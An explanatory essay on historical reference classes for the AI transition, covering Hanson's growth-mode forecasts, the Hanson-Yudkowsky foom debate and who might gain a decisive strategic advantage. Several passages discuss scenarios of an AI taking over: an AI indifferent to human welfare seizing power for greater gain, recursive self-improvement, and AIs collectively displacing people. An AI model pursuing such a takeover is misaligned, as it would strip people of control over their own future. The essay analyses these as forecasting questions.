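# Historical reference classes for the AI transition: farming, industry, the atomic bomb and the rise of humans

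## Four historical comparisons and what a decisive advantage means

The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, including research, that people do now. Forecasters disagree about whether it will leave one actor (a state, a company, perhaps an AI) able to dominate everyone else. There is no past AI transition to study, so many of them reason from earlier transformations, often one of these four: the rise of humans, the agricultural revolution, the Industrial Revolution and the American atomic bomb. Latecomers fared very differently in the four, so a forecast depends heavily on which comparison the forecaster chooses.

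### The four cases

The ancestors of humans split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. They gradually developed upright walking, stone tools, larger brains and, at some disputed date, language, which let them build on the knowledge of earlier generations. *Homo erectus* spread over much of the Old World well over a million years ago. Modern humans arose in Africa some 300,000 years ago and took tens of thousands of years to settle most of the rest of the globe. The other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, died out, though some of their genes survive in living people. Chimpanzees survive, but their forests are shrinking and humans control what happens to that land.

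Farming began a little over ten thousand years ago, when people in the Near East started living on crops and herds instead of wild food. People in China, Mexico and elsewhere later did the same independently, so farming had no single first mover. It took thousands of years to cover most of the land that could support it. Some foragers lost their land to farmers, some married into farming villages, and others copied the farmers' crops and methods.

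The Industrial Revolution started in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, with coal, steam power and mechanized spinning. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States industrialized over the following decades, Japan in the late nineteenth century, and large parts of Asia only after 1945. Britain became the world's leading manufacturer, but the United States and Germany overtook it before the First World War. Countries outside the industrial core fell far behind, and European states colonized many of them.

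The atomic bomb is the shortest of the cases, and the only one led by a single government carrying out a plan. The United States built the bomb during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and used it against Japan in August 1945. The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. The bomb changed war and diplomacy, but unlike farming and industry, it did not change how fast the world economy grows.

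### Reasoning from past cases

You can estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take by going through the job stage by stage, or by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, opens with a 1993 passage in which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish these two ways of forecasting. The first, the inside view, uses the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and how events might unfold. The second, the outside view, uses "the statistics of a class of cases", called the reference class.

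Hanson thinks most writing about the future of AI takes the inside view, and that people forget how quickly errors pile up when they reason from details. His own reference class consists of the rise of humans, farming and industry, to which he sometimes adds the first animal brains. But somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Two people who both take the outside view can pick different classes and trade analogies without settling their disagreement. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, calls this by its old nickname, "reference class tennis".

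The argument over AI took much of its present shape in late 2008, when Hanson, of George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live rematch from 2011. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Parts of the debate are now dated. Hanson expected emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers, to arrive before AI that programmers write directly, and Alexander thinks the quick progress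 of machine learning has probably made Hanson's position less relevant. But later writers have continued to argue both sides. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case for gradual change in 2018, and people still debate Yudkowsky's question from the rematch, whether the next big thing will look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution.

The atomic comparison is prominent in arguments about national policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The paper contrasts this with a path like that of the Industrial Revolution, in which the leading state need not gain such an advantage.

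### Doubling times, takeoff and self-improvement

Comparisons between eras often use doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows at a steady rate *g* per year doubles roughly every 0.69/*g* years. At 2.8 percent a year, close to the world economy's recent pace, output doubles about every 25 years and grows sixteenfold in a century. An economy that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson calls a long era with a roughly steady doubling time a growth mode, and forecasts that in the next one the economy will double every week to month. Growth is hyperbolic if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

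Takeoff is the passage from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far beyond any person. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years, though some writers reserve "slow" for a takeoff that takes decades. How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. Christiano predicts a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff could happen in a week, but he also wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Readers of the 2008 debate tend to remember him as expecting it to take a week.

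He expected speed because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. People have invented writing, mathematics and science to help them think, but the human brain has changed little since the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite even the part of itself that does the rewriting. If the first round of changes made it better at finding the next, each round could help produce another, but the process would die out if the gains were too small. Participants in the debate call a rapid burst of this kind inside one project "foom".

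Hanson began the debate with a business version of the idea. He imagined a firm called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the team of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s, Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. The comparison astonished Yudkowsky, who attributed much of the difference to feedback, because Engelbart's inventions did little to speed up further invention.

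### Having an advantage, using it, and merely being ahead

The usual term for this kind of lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his definition in *Superintelligence 7* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

Domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, because the holder may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks. Today's nuclear powers fall short of domination because none could rule the rest, even though the largest could wreck one another. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponent. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)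 applies this point to AI, arguing that a very advanced system might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have only current AI but none over rivals who are slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* offers a more concrete test for a state with nuclear-armed rivals, which is whether the AI could undermine their ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

An entity with such an advantage has the option of becoming a singleton, but may not take it. Yudkowsky (2008) defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave some local entity with this option. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military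 as one kind.

A group or an AI with a decisive advantage might not use it. The most direct use would be to stop all other AI programs by force and so make the lead permanent, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people tend to avoid all-or-nothing gambles and partly because conspirators have to fear each other. Yudkowsky illustrated the incentive with invented numbers, in which an AI indifferent to human welfare might get ten units of value from sharing its technology and trading, and a thousand from taking over. These numbers are not evidence of how large the gap would be, and the example assumes that a takeover would succeed.

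Hanson disliked this kind of talk because people can come to see any technology as winner-take-all merely by expecting others to see it that way. A group that believes it is in a total war will hoard its discoveries and refuse to trade. Yudkowsky answered that such expectations can fulfil themselves only in a middle range of cases, where sharing keeps the leader in check but hoarding lets it pull far ahead. He thought AI fell outside that range because, even if everyone shared everything up to some date, whoever made the next discovery might be able to take over the world.

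Being richer or stronger than others is different from having a decisive advantage, and the debate sometimes blurred the two. As Hanson recalled it, the motion of the 2011 rematch was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. That is a claim about first-mover advantage, meaning what the first group to enter a new growth mode gains relative to everyone else. If one country ended up with a third of the world's output, that might well be enough for Yudkowsky's side to win the motion, but the country would still have to bargain with those who produced the rest.

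In a guest note to Grace's post, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comments that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. One commenter objected that a project could succeed with much less if it controlled the right things, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The objection has some merit, but it also implies that a rich, poorly defended leader is vulnerable. Christiano thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

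### Who might hold it

A group can have a decisive advantage only if it can act together. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because their owners might use them for different ends. She thinks this is what usually happens with new technologies.

The smallest possible holder of a decisive advantage is a single AI pursuing its own aims, the case Yudkowsky worried about most. A company might hold the advantage through a system it controls, and so might one person inside the company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help an individual seize power. Much policy writing is about a state, usually the United States or China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written in favour of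 a coalition of democracies that might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage over autocracies. The people who build a system may not be the ones who decide how to use it. The American government decided where to drop the atomic bomb that physicists and engineers had designed.

A species is the largest and oddest candidate for the holder of a decisive advantage. Humans dominate other animals, but this has not given any person, tribe or state dominance over the rest of humanity, and humanity as a whole has never made a decision. A forecast modelled on the rise of humans can therefore mean either that AIs as a group will dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees, or that one AI will dominate everyone, including other AIs. In the first case, AIs could collectively displace people without any single AI or owner ever holding a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

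## Hanson's growth modes and the forecast drawn from them

Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every week to month by fitting a curve to two million years of estimated output. He announced a first version to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. He revised the underlying paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), several times, and by May 2000 he preferred a range of one to three weeks.

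### Two million years of output

World product is the market value of everything people produce in a year. Economists have measured it reasonably well for only a century or two. In 1998 the economic historian Brad DeLong extended the series back to one million B.C. For most of that time nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to production. DeLong combined existing population estimates with a rule linking income per person to how fast the population grew.

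Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 B.C. onward. The earlier ones came from a single forty-year-old source, and he replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 B.C. This gave him 54 data points. His unit of output is one person living at subsistence, so a modern worker who produces fifty times a subsistence income counts as fifty people. He preferred output to population because, over the last century or so, wealth has grown much faster than the number of people.

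### Joining one era to the next

Hanson's first model treated world product as a sum of exponential terms, each doubling at its own fixed interval. A term that starts tiny but doubles quickly has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the rest. Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. Hanson identified the 230,000-year, 860-year and 15-year terms with foraging (which he calls hunting), farming and industry. The 58-year term matched no particular era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry, but the fit was visibly much worse without it.

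He therefore replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the contribution of the old growth mode, *y* is that of the new one, and the power *a* sets how the two combine. If *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If *a* is very large, the result is close to the bigger of the two, so growth switches to the new rate almost at once. If *a* is close to zero, the switch is very slow. This is because the total's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When *a* is small, *y* can multiply many times over while its weight barely changes. For three modes, Hanson combined foraging with farming and then combined the result with industry, using a separate power for each step.

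The best fit had doubling times of 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The power was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the two modes were substitutes, and a power below 1 as a sign that they were complements. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor, while better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farm technology.

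The industrial transition is smoother than the farming one when measured in doublings of the new economy, although it is faster in years. With Hanson's parameters, the farming mode's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which is fewer than three doublings of a farming economy. The same rise for the industrial mode takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy doublings of an industrial economy at its full speed.

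The fitted transition is so slow that it is still going on. The industrial mode's contribution overtakes the older one only in 2020, which is why the economy of 2000 was doubling about every 15 years rather than every six. Hanson had to count much of the non-farm economy as part of the "old" mode. He looked for the new mode in science, where the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, but he thought the match was weak. A simpler explanation for at least part of the slowness is that the total combines countries that each industrialized quickly but at different dates, so it changes slowly.

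### From past speed-ups to the next one

In 2008 Hanson gave rounder figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. For industry he used the observed doubling time of 15 years instead of the 6.3 years from the fit, which lowers the speed-up over farming from 144 times to 60.

| Era | Doubling time (2000 fit) | Doubling time (2008 article) | Speed-up over previous era (2000 fit) | Speed-up over previous era (2008 article) | Doublings (2008 article) |
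|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | – | – | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years | 246 times | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years | 144 times | about 60 times | 10 so far |

The forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the last two and speed up growth by 60 to 250 times. That would cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to between three months and about three weeks. Yet Hanson's article forecasts a doubling time of "somewhere from a week to a month", and he does not explain the difference.

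He probably divided the 6.3 years from the earlier fit, which gives 38 days and 9 days. His essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted on a mailing list, supports this guess. In it, Hanson says the economy is slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years, and he forecasts a new doubling time of 7 to 16 days. If that is where the month comes from, the estimate mixes two sets of numbers. The speed-up of 60 times goes with an industrial doubling time of 15 years. If the true doubling time is six years, the speed-up should be about 144 times. Still, even the slowest of these versions, a doubling every three months, would multiply world output sixteenfold in a year.

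The date is much less certain than the speed. The economy has already doubled more times in the industrial era than it did in the foraging or farming era, so by that measure the next transition is overdue. The same reasoning gave arrival dates of 1976 and 1996 in the 2000 paper. To get a date still in the future, Hanson used an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size sixteen times, and estimated about 2075.

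Hanson also worked out how the change would look to people living through it if it were as gradual as the change to industry. In the 2004 essay, world growth would be 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. People who waited for clear evidence would have two or three years to prepare.

### Why machine labor might do it

Most inventions do not change the economy's growth rate. Hanson points out that even a very large improvement in one part of the economy has diminishing returns, because the other parts have not improved with it. Farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small percentage of a rich economy. Radical nanotechnology would cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, but manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. Wages, however, were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement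 for human workers would affect almost every part of the economy at once.

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without any such explosion. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as a landscape, where higher ground represents tasks that are harder for machines and the sea rises as machines improve. Machines take over the flooded tasks, which makes the tasks still on dry land more valuable, so people keep working and the slow growth of the human population limits how fast the economy can grow. But many tasks may lie on a broad plateau, at about the level where a machine can do most of what a person can. A small rise would then flood a large part of the economy at once. Emulations would have this effect because a copied brain could do nearly everything the original could.

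Once that happened, firms could make workers far faster than parents and schools can raise them, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Faster growth would also fund more computers and more research on them, so computing would improve faster.

This is a good argument for faster growth, but it does not establish that output would double in weeks. In one result from Hanson's own economic model of machine intelligence, quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, world output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. That is about ten times the ordinary rate, well short of sixty times. Hanson says simple models can also produce doubling times of a month or a week under different assumptions. The economics therefore makes a large speed-up believable, but the estimate of a week to a month comes from the historical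 pattern.

Finney raised another difficulty when he reposted the 2004 essay. Hanson had concluded elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, and that a single invention was unlikely to make it grow very fast. The plateau partly answers this, because when computers help with only some tasks, growth is still limited by the people who do the rest. But it does not show that factories, power lines and laws could change within weeks.

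### How much the record can bear

Two speed-ups, of 60 and 250, are a very small sample. The next could easily be 10 or 1,000, and industry could also be the last growth mode. In his paper, Hanson gets a third value by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. That gives a speed-up of about 150, which is close to the other two. But the brain figure is based on the size of an organ in the largest-brained animals of each period, while the figures for the other eras are based on the total output of a population. Hanson concedes that the two are not directly comparable, but he still relies on the brain era for his later arrival date because he has nothing better.

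The method does better than one might expect on a hypothetical test. A forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's figures for foraging and farming would have known of one speed-up, by a factor of about 250. Assuming another of the same size, the forecaster would have predicted that the next economy would double in a little under four years. That is two to four times too fast, depending on which doubling time for industry one accepts, but far closer than the 900 years implied by extrapolating from the farming era. The forecast of the date would have been much less accurate, and one success is little evidence that the method is reliable.

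Hanson ran a more modest test by refitting his models to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The substitution formula, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the changeover to industry around 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But industrial growth was already under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether the models can predict a growth mode that hasn't started.

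Hanson's preferred fit implies growth of about 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, the two decades after he wrote, which would multiply output 2.7 times. In the series compiled by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, output only doubled. Part of the gap arises because DeLong added an allowance for better and more varied goods that Roodman leaves out. Even so, there is no sign yet that the economy is approaching a doubling time of six years.

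The prehistoric figures are the weakest part. Roodman objects that the estimate of ten thousand people came from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people now living, and the total population at the time may have been larger. The figure of half a million seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its source multiplied an inhabited area by a population density, which should have given about 9.65 million, more than double Hanson's figure of four million at the start of farming. With the corrected figure, the population would have shrunk over the last 700,000 years of the foraging era, so the era would no longer show steady growth.

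Roodman does not think the corrected number is right either, and went back to the old estimates that Hanson had discarded. The choice of estimates affects the size of the speed-up from foraging to farming. A table that Finney (2000) quoted from a March 2000 draft of Hanson's paper gives foraging a doubling time of 130,000 years. Hanson (2000) announced new prehistoric figures that April, and the doubling time in the May revision is 224,000 years. If the farming economy doubles every 909 years, the revision raises the speed-up from a factor of about 140 to about 250.

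Later data are better, but the published series are less independent than their number suggests. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for a book on the long-term future, found only two serious attempts to estimate global economic growth over the long run, DeLong's and the one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Both rely on the same 1978 atlas of population history. DeLong's rule for estimating income is based on the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when incomes were already rising above subsistence. For the first thousand years A.D., it gives a substantial rise in income per person, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

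None of this changes the broad finding that farming populations grew hundreds of times faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies dozens of times faster than farming ones. If the estimate of the number of early humans were off by a factor of ten, the first speed-up would change from about 250 times to about 400 times. But Hanson's model depends on growth having been steady within each era, which is doubtful.

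### Growth that never settles

If growth was not steady within eras, there may have been no eras. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy. The simplest equation for such a pattern is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where *y* is world product and *s* and *B* are constants. The growth rate is then s · y^B. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives an easy example with population. Start with 100 million people in the year 1 and a first doubling that takes a thousand years, and let each later doubling take half as long as the one before. There are 200 million people by 1000, 400 million by 1500, 800 million by 1750, and infinitely many before 2000.

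The mechanism is that more people have more ideas, which lead to better techniques that can feed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of population data and gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. They chose the exact day as a joke, and that date has now passed.

Hanson tried fitting a hyperbola to his data but rejected it because its average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison was not quite fair, since his own models have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs at most three. Roodman turns the hyperbola into a statistical model in a paper he finished in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. His growth rate is roughly s · y^B, where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants, plus a usually negative constant for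 decay and random shocks. A plague or a run of bad harvests shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so a single shock can delay later growth by centuries.

Using data from 10,000 B.C. onward, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Half of the model's simulated futures reach infinity by 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, and that it could speed up enormously, perhaps through AI, or collapse. He does not expect infinite output, which physics rules out. The date also depends heavily on the measure used. When he fits the same model to population instead of output, the median moves to 2175.

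His model fits poorly over the period for which we have the best data. Growth was faster than it predicts during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been slower than it predicts since 1960. Hanson's modes would produce roughly this pattern, a jump in the growth rate followed by a long level stretch. But people who favor the hyperbola have an explanation for the level stretch. Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Christiano, argues on Slate Star Codex that the feedback broke around 1960, when families stopped having as many children as they could afford. Wealth went into machines instead, and as he puts it, "tractors can't invent things". On this view the Industrial Revolution changed whether growth went into more people or richer ones, but not the trend in total output. Alexander calls the idea very speculative and admits that the British figures show it much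 less clearly than the world figures do.

The matter would be hard to settle with the ancient data, because the two descriptions look alike over the long run. Roodman points out that if each of Hanson's modes lasts about ten doublings and runs a hundred times faster than the one before, the eras shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would also end at a finite date. The descriptions also largely agree about AI. In Alexander's version, AI would let people turn money into researchers again and so restart the feedback, while Hanson expects a jump to a new steady growth rate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *phase transitions and agi* argues that the long record matters mainly as support for the link between population and technology, and that even if Hanson is right about the sequence, we can learn very little from it about the time between transitions. In *modeling the human trajectory*,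 his plain-language account for Coefficient Giving, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but he does not claim to know whether the current one will.

### Productivity that rises in equal steps

A third description denies that growth in the modern period is even exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that went into it. The usual assumption is that productivity grows by a steady percentage. They compared this with an additive rule:

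A(t + τ) = A(t) + b·τ + noise

Here *A* is productivity, τ is the number of years ahead, and *b* is a yearly increment that changes only slowly. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent once productivity had doubled, about 40 years later.

They repeatedly used each rule to forecast American productivity ten years ahead, with data that begin in 1890. They initially gave the additive rule a 10 percent chance of being the better one, and by 2022 the evidence had raised this close to certainty. The additive rule also forecast better in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the percentage rule's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger. The result for China was ambiguous.

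These findings do not reach back to farming, and they concern productivity, while Hanson's series measures output. World output can keep growing by a steady percentage while productivity in the leading countries rises only linearly, if the workforce and capital grow and poorer countries catch up. But population growth is slowing, and catching up eventually ends. If Jones and colleagues are right, growth in the industrial mode is more likely to slow than to speed up toward Hanson's six years, unless something new happens.

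In the paper's American data, the yearly increment roughly tripled once, around 1930, and neither rule could have predicted it. Additive growth can therefore still accelerate suddenly, and a large acceleration caused by AI would not contradict the paper. It would be a jump in the yearly increment, however, and the additive rule does not imply that the jump must be sixtyfold.

### What growth rates leave out

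All three descriptions concern totals or averages, so they do not show who produced the output. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output doubles its economy every month while no other economy grows. After seven months it produces more than half of world output, which has risen about 2.3-fold. World output would have risen by the same amount if every country had grown by about 12 percent a month and kept its old share. A forecast of total output therefore does not show whether one country will overtake the rest of the world combined.

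In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson says that the next transition would change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly". He gives separate reasons, based on how knowledge spreads, for thinking that leaders gain less with each transition. His 2008 article describes a kind of winner-take-all outcome in which investors would copy the few human minds that made the most productive workers, so trillions of emulations might descend from a handful of people. Those copies would still work for many different owners, and Hanson expected the wealth of landowners and owners of machine-making firms to grow about as fast as the economy.

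## Why Hanson expects leaders to gain less in each transition

In *History of Transition Inequality*, posted in June 2008, Hanson concluded that the pioneers' gains over everyone else had shrunk from one transition to the next. If that continues, the leaders of an AI transition will do moderately well, and no AI in a basement will take over the world.

### The trend in descendants

Hanson mostly measured leaders' gains by counting their descendants. In the transition to multicellular life, a lineage that was probably tiny came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. In the rise of humans, our ancestors went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now, and later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers gained less. Hanson attributed about 20 to 50 percent of the later population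 in Europe, Africa and Bali to invading farmers, a range geneticists can now check with ancient DNA. The rest descended from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive.

For industry, Hanson started with Western Europe's share of world population in 1500, which was about 18 percent. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans, and concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5. But 50 divided by 18 is about 2.8, so his figures allow a slightly larger gain.

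The size of the starting group matters more than this slip. A group with 18 percent of the world's people can multiply its share by at most 5.6, even if it replaces everyone else. A thousand early humans in a population of a million could multiply theirs by up to 1,000. If Hanson had chosen Britain, which had roughly 1 percent of the world's people in 1500, the limit would have been about 100. Part of the decline therefore comes from his choice of a much larger group as the leader. His starting date has the opposite effect. Spain and Portugal began settling the Americas centuries before steam power, so some of the gain he attributes to industry had other causes.

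The older cases are also weak evidence. Plants, animals and fungi became multicellular separately, and they did not replace single-celled organisms, which still thrive. Plants do make up most of the mass of living things, so one commenter on Hanson's post went too far in writing that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting to look at. Population bottlenecks can also result from bad luck instead of a superior rival. Hanson mentions groups of about seventy people who apparently colonized Polynesia and the New World, but those places were empty, so the settlers displaced nobody. The remaining evidence is the contrast between the other kinds of human, who died out, and the foragers, many of whom survived the arrival of farming.

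### Output and power

Hanson conceded that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP than in descendants, which seriously weakens the last step of his trend. Counting people gave much the same answer as counting output while most people lived near subsistence, but Hanson notes in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) that population no longer tracks the economy.

Population share and income share can give very different estimates of a group's gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a third of the people alive today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500 and earn three times as much as everyone else. They would receive 60 percent of the world's income. If incomes had been equal in 1500, the group's share of income would have grown 3.3-fold since then, while its share of the population would have grown 1.9-fold.

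Incomes do differ by ancestry. An article on the economics site VoxEU compares 125 countries by the share of each population's ancestors who lived in Europe in 1500. That share accounts for 44 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 2000, while the share of people who speak one of five western European languages accounts for only 12 percent. The comparison supports Hanson's concession about GDP, but it does not show that an early start in industry caused the difference, because European settlers also took land and brought their own laws and schools.

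Another commenter on Hanson's post thought the inequality that matters is in power, "as vague as that is". Early farmers could take a neighbor's land, but they could not govern other continents. Industrial Britain and France ruled hundreds of millions of people who were not their descendants. Measured by power, the leaders' advantage was smaller in farming than in the rise of humans, but it grew again with industry, though most of the colonies later became independent. Power is the closest of the three measures to what people fear from AI, and the leaders' advantage in power has not declined steadily enough to extrapolate.

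### Generations in a head start

Even if the trend is doubtful, the causes Hanson proposes for it could still limit what a leader in AI gains. One is that the economy now doubles in fewer human generations, which leaves a successful group less time to outbreed the others.

Hanson had worked out a related effect in *Natural Genocide*, another post from that period. In his model, each disaster kills half the people in one half of a population, and copies of people from the other half replace them. On his assumptions, ten such disasters cut the typical lineage to about half its former size, even though the average size stays the same. After a hundred, a lineage that began with a thousand members has probably died out. The forager population took a quarter of a million years to double, and several such disasters could happen in a tenth of that time, so most lineages disappeared. Farming populations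 grew fast enough for a lineage to survive if it suffered fewer than one of these disasters per century.

The same reasoning applies to a group with a real advantage. Hanson supposes that the group's head start, the time before others find similar innovations, lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. The table uses one-tenth for that fraction and 25 years for a human generation. The last row is hypothetical and combines the monthly doubling in Hanson's forecast with an AI system that takes an hour to copy.

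| Era | Doubling time | Time per generation | Generations per doubling | Generations in the head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 25 years | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Farming | 900 years | 25 years | 36 | 3.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 25 years | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| AI (hypothetical) | 1 month | 1 hour | 720 | 72 |

The trend reverses in the last row, where the leader has more generations to work with than the first farmers had. Hanson acknowledged that this cause is sensitive to changes in generation times. But each new copy needs a computer to run on, so once a developer has filled its machines, its AI workforce can grow only as fast as it can get more machines. The copies also need useful work. *AI & Humans*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says that an organization can add as many present-day AI agents as it needs and put them to work at once, but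 that the hard part is giving each of them meaningful, complementary work.

The assumption that a leader's head start is one-tenth of a doubling time is also doubtful. For industry, that would be eighteen months, but Japan began to industrialize about a century after Britain. Even at the slower growth rates of the time, the British economy doubled more than once in that period.

### Copying the leader

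Hanson's second reason for expecting leaders to gain less is that people have become better at sharing information, which lets latecomers adopt an innovation before its inventors displace them. An animal cannot teach a useful mutation to its neighbors, so the mutation spreads only as the animal's descendants crowd out the rest. But foragers could watch farmers and plant crops themselves.

By 2022 Hanson thought all four great jumps in the rate of innovation had come from better ways to spread innovations. The first two were natural selection and human culture. The third was plausibly the wider travel and trade that came with settled farming, and the fourth, his least confident guess, was the rise of science. A reader objected that natural selection and culture also create new things, so better diffusion may not fully explain the jumps. Hanson also saw that his own forecast about brain emulations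 did not fit, because growth in that scenario speeds up mainly for other reasons. The same is true of any AI transition in which cheap machine labor drives the growth, so the next transition might do little to help laggards copy the leader.

In 2008 a commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* raised what is probably the best objection to this cause. Farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because outsiders can usually work them out. But an AI's owner can keep the code on a private server, where it is extremely difficult to reverse engineer, and could even put it in robots with tamper-proof hardware. The commenter concluded that AI might create more inequality than farming or industry did.

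The objection is strongest for a system that its developer uses only internally. If the developer sells access, rivals can study the system's answers, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Theft would also transfer more of the advantage than it did in the industrial era. Someone who stole the plans for a spinning machine still needed mechanics, materials and a source of power, but a stolen AI system can run on any large enough set of suitable computers. A developer could therefore keep a long lead through secrecy and lose it suddenly if the system were stolen.

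People may not benefit even if the information spreads. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might trade improvements that humans had no way to apply to their own brains. People cannot adopt a better design for thinking in the way that foragers could take up farming. Hanson's second cause may therefore keep AI projects level with one another while all of them move far ahead of humans.

### Needing the rest of the world

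Hanson's third cause is interdependence. As people come to depend on others over larger areas, small groups find it harder to displace everyone else. Hanson treats Western Europe as the unit that industrialized. Britain started the process but gained little on its neighbors, while Western Europe as a whole gained considerably more on outsiders.

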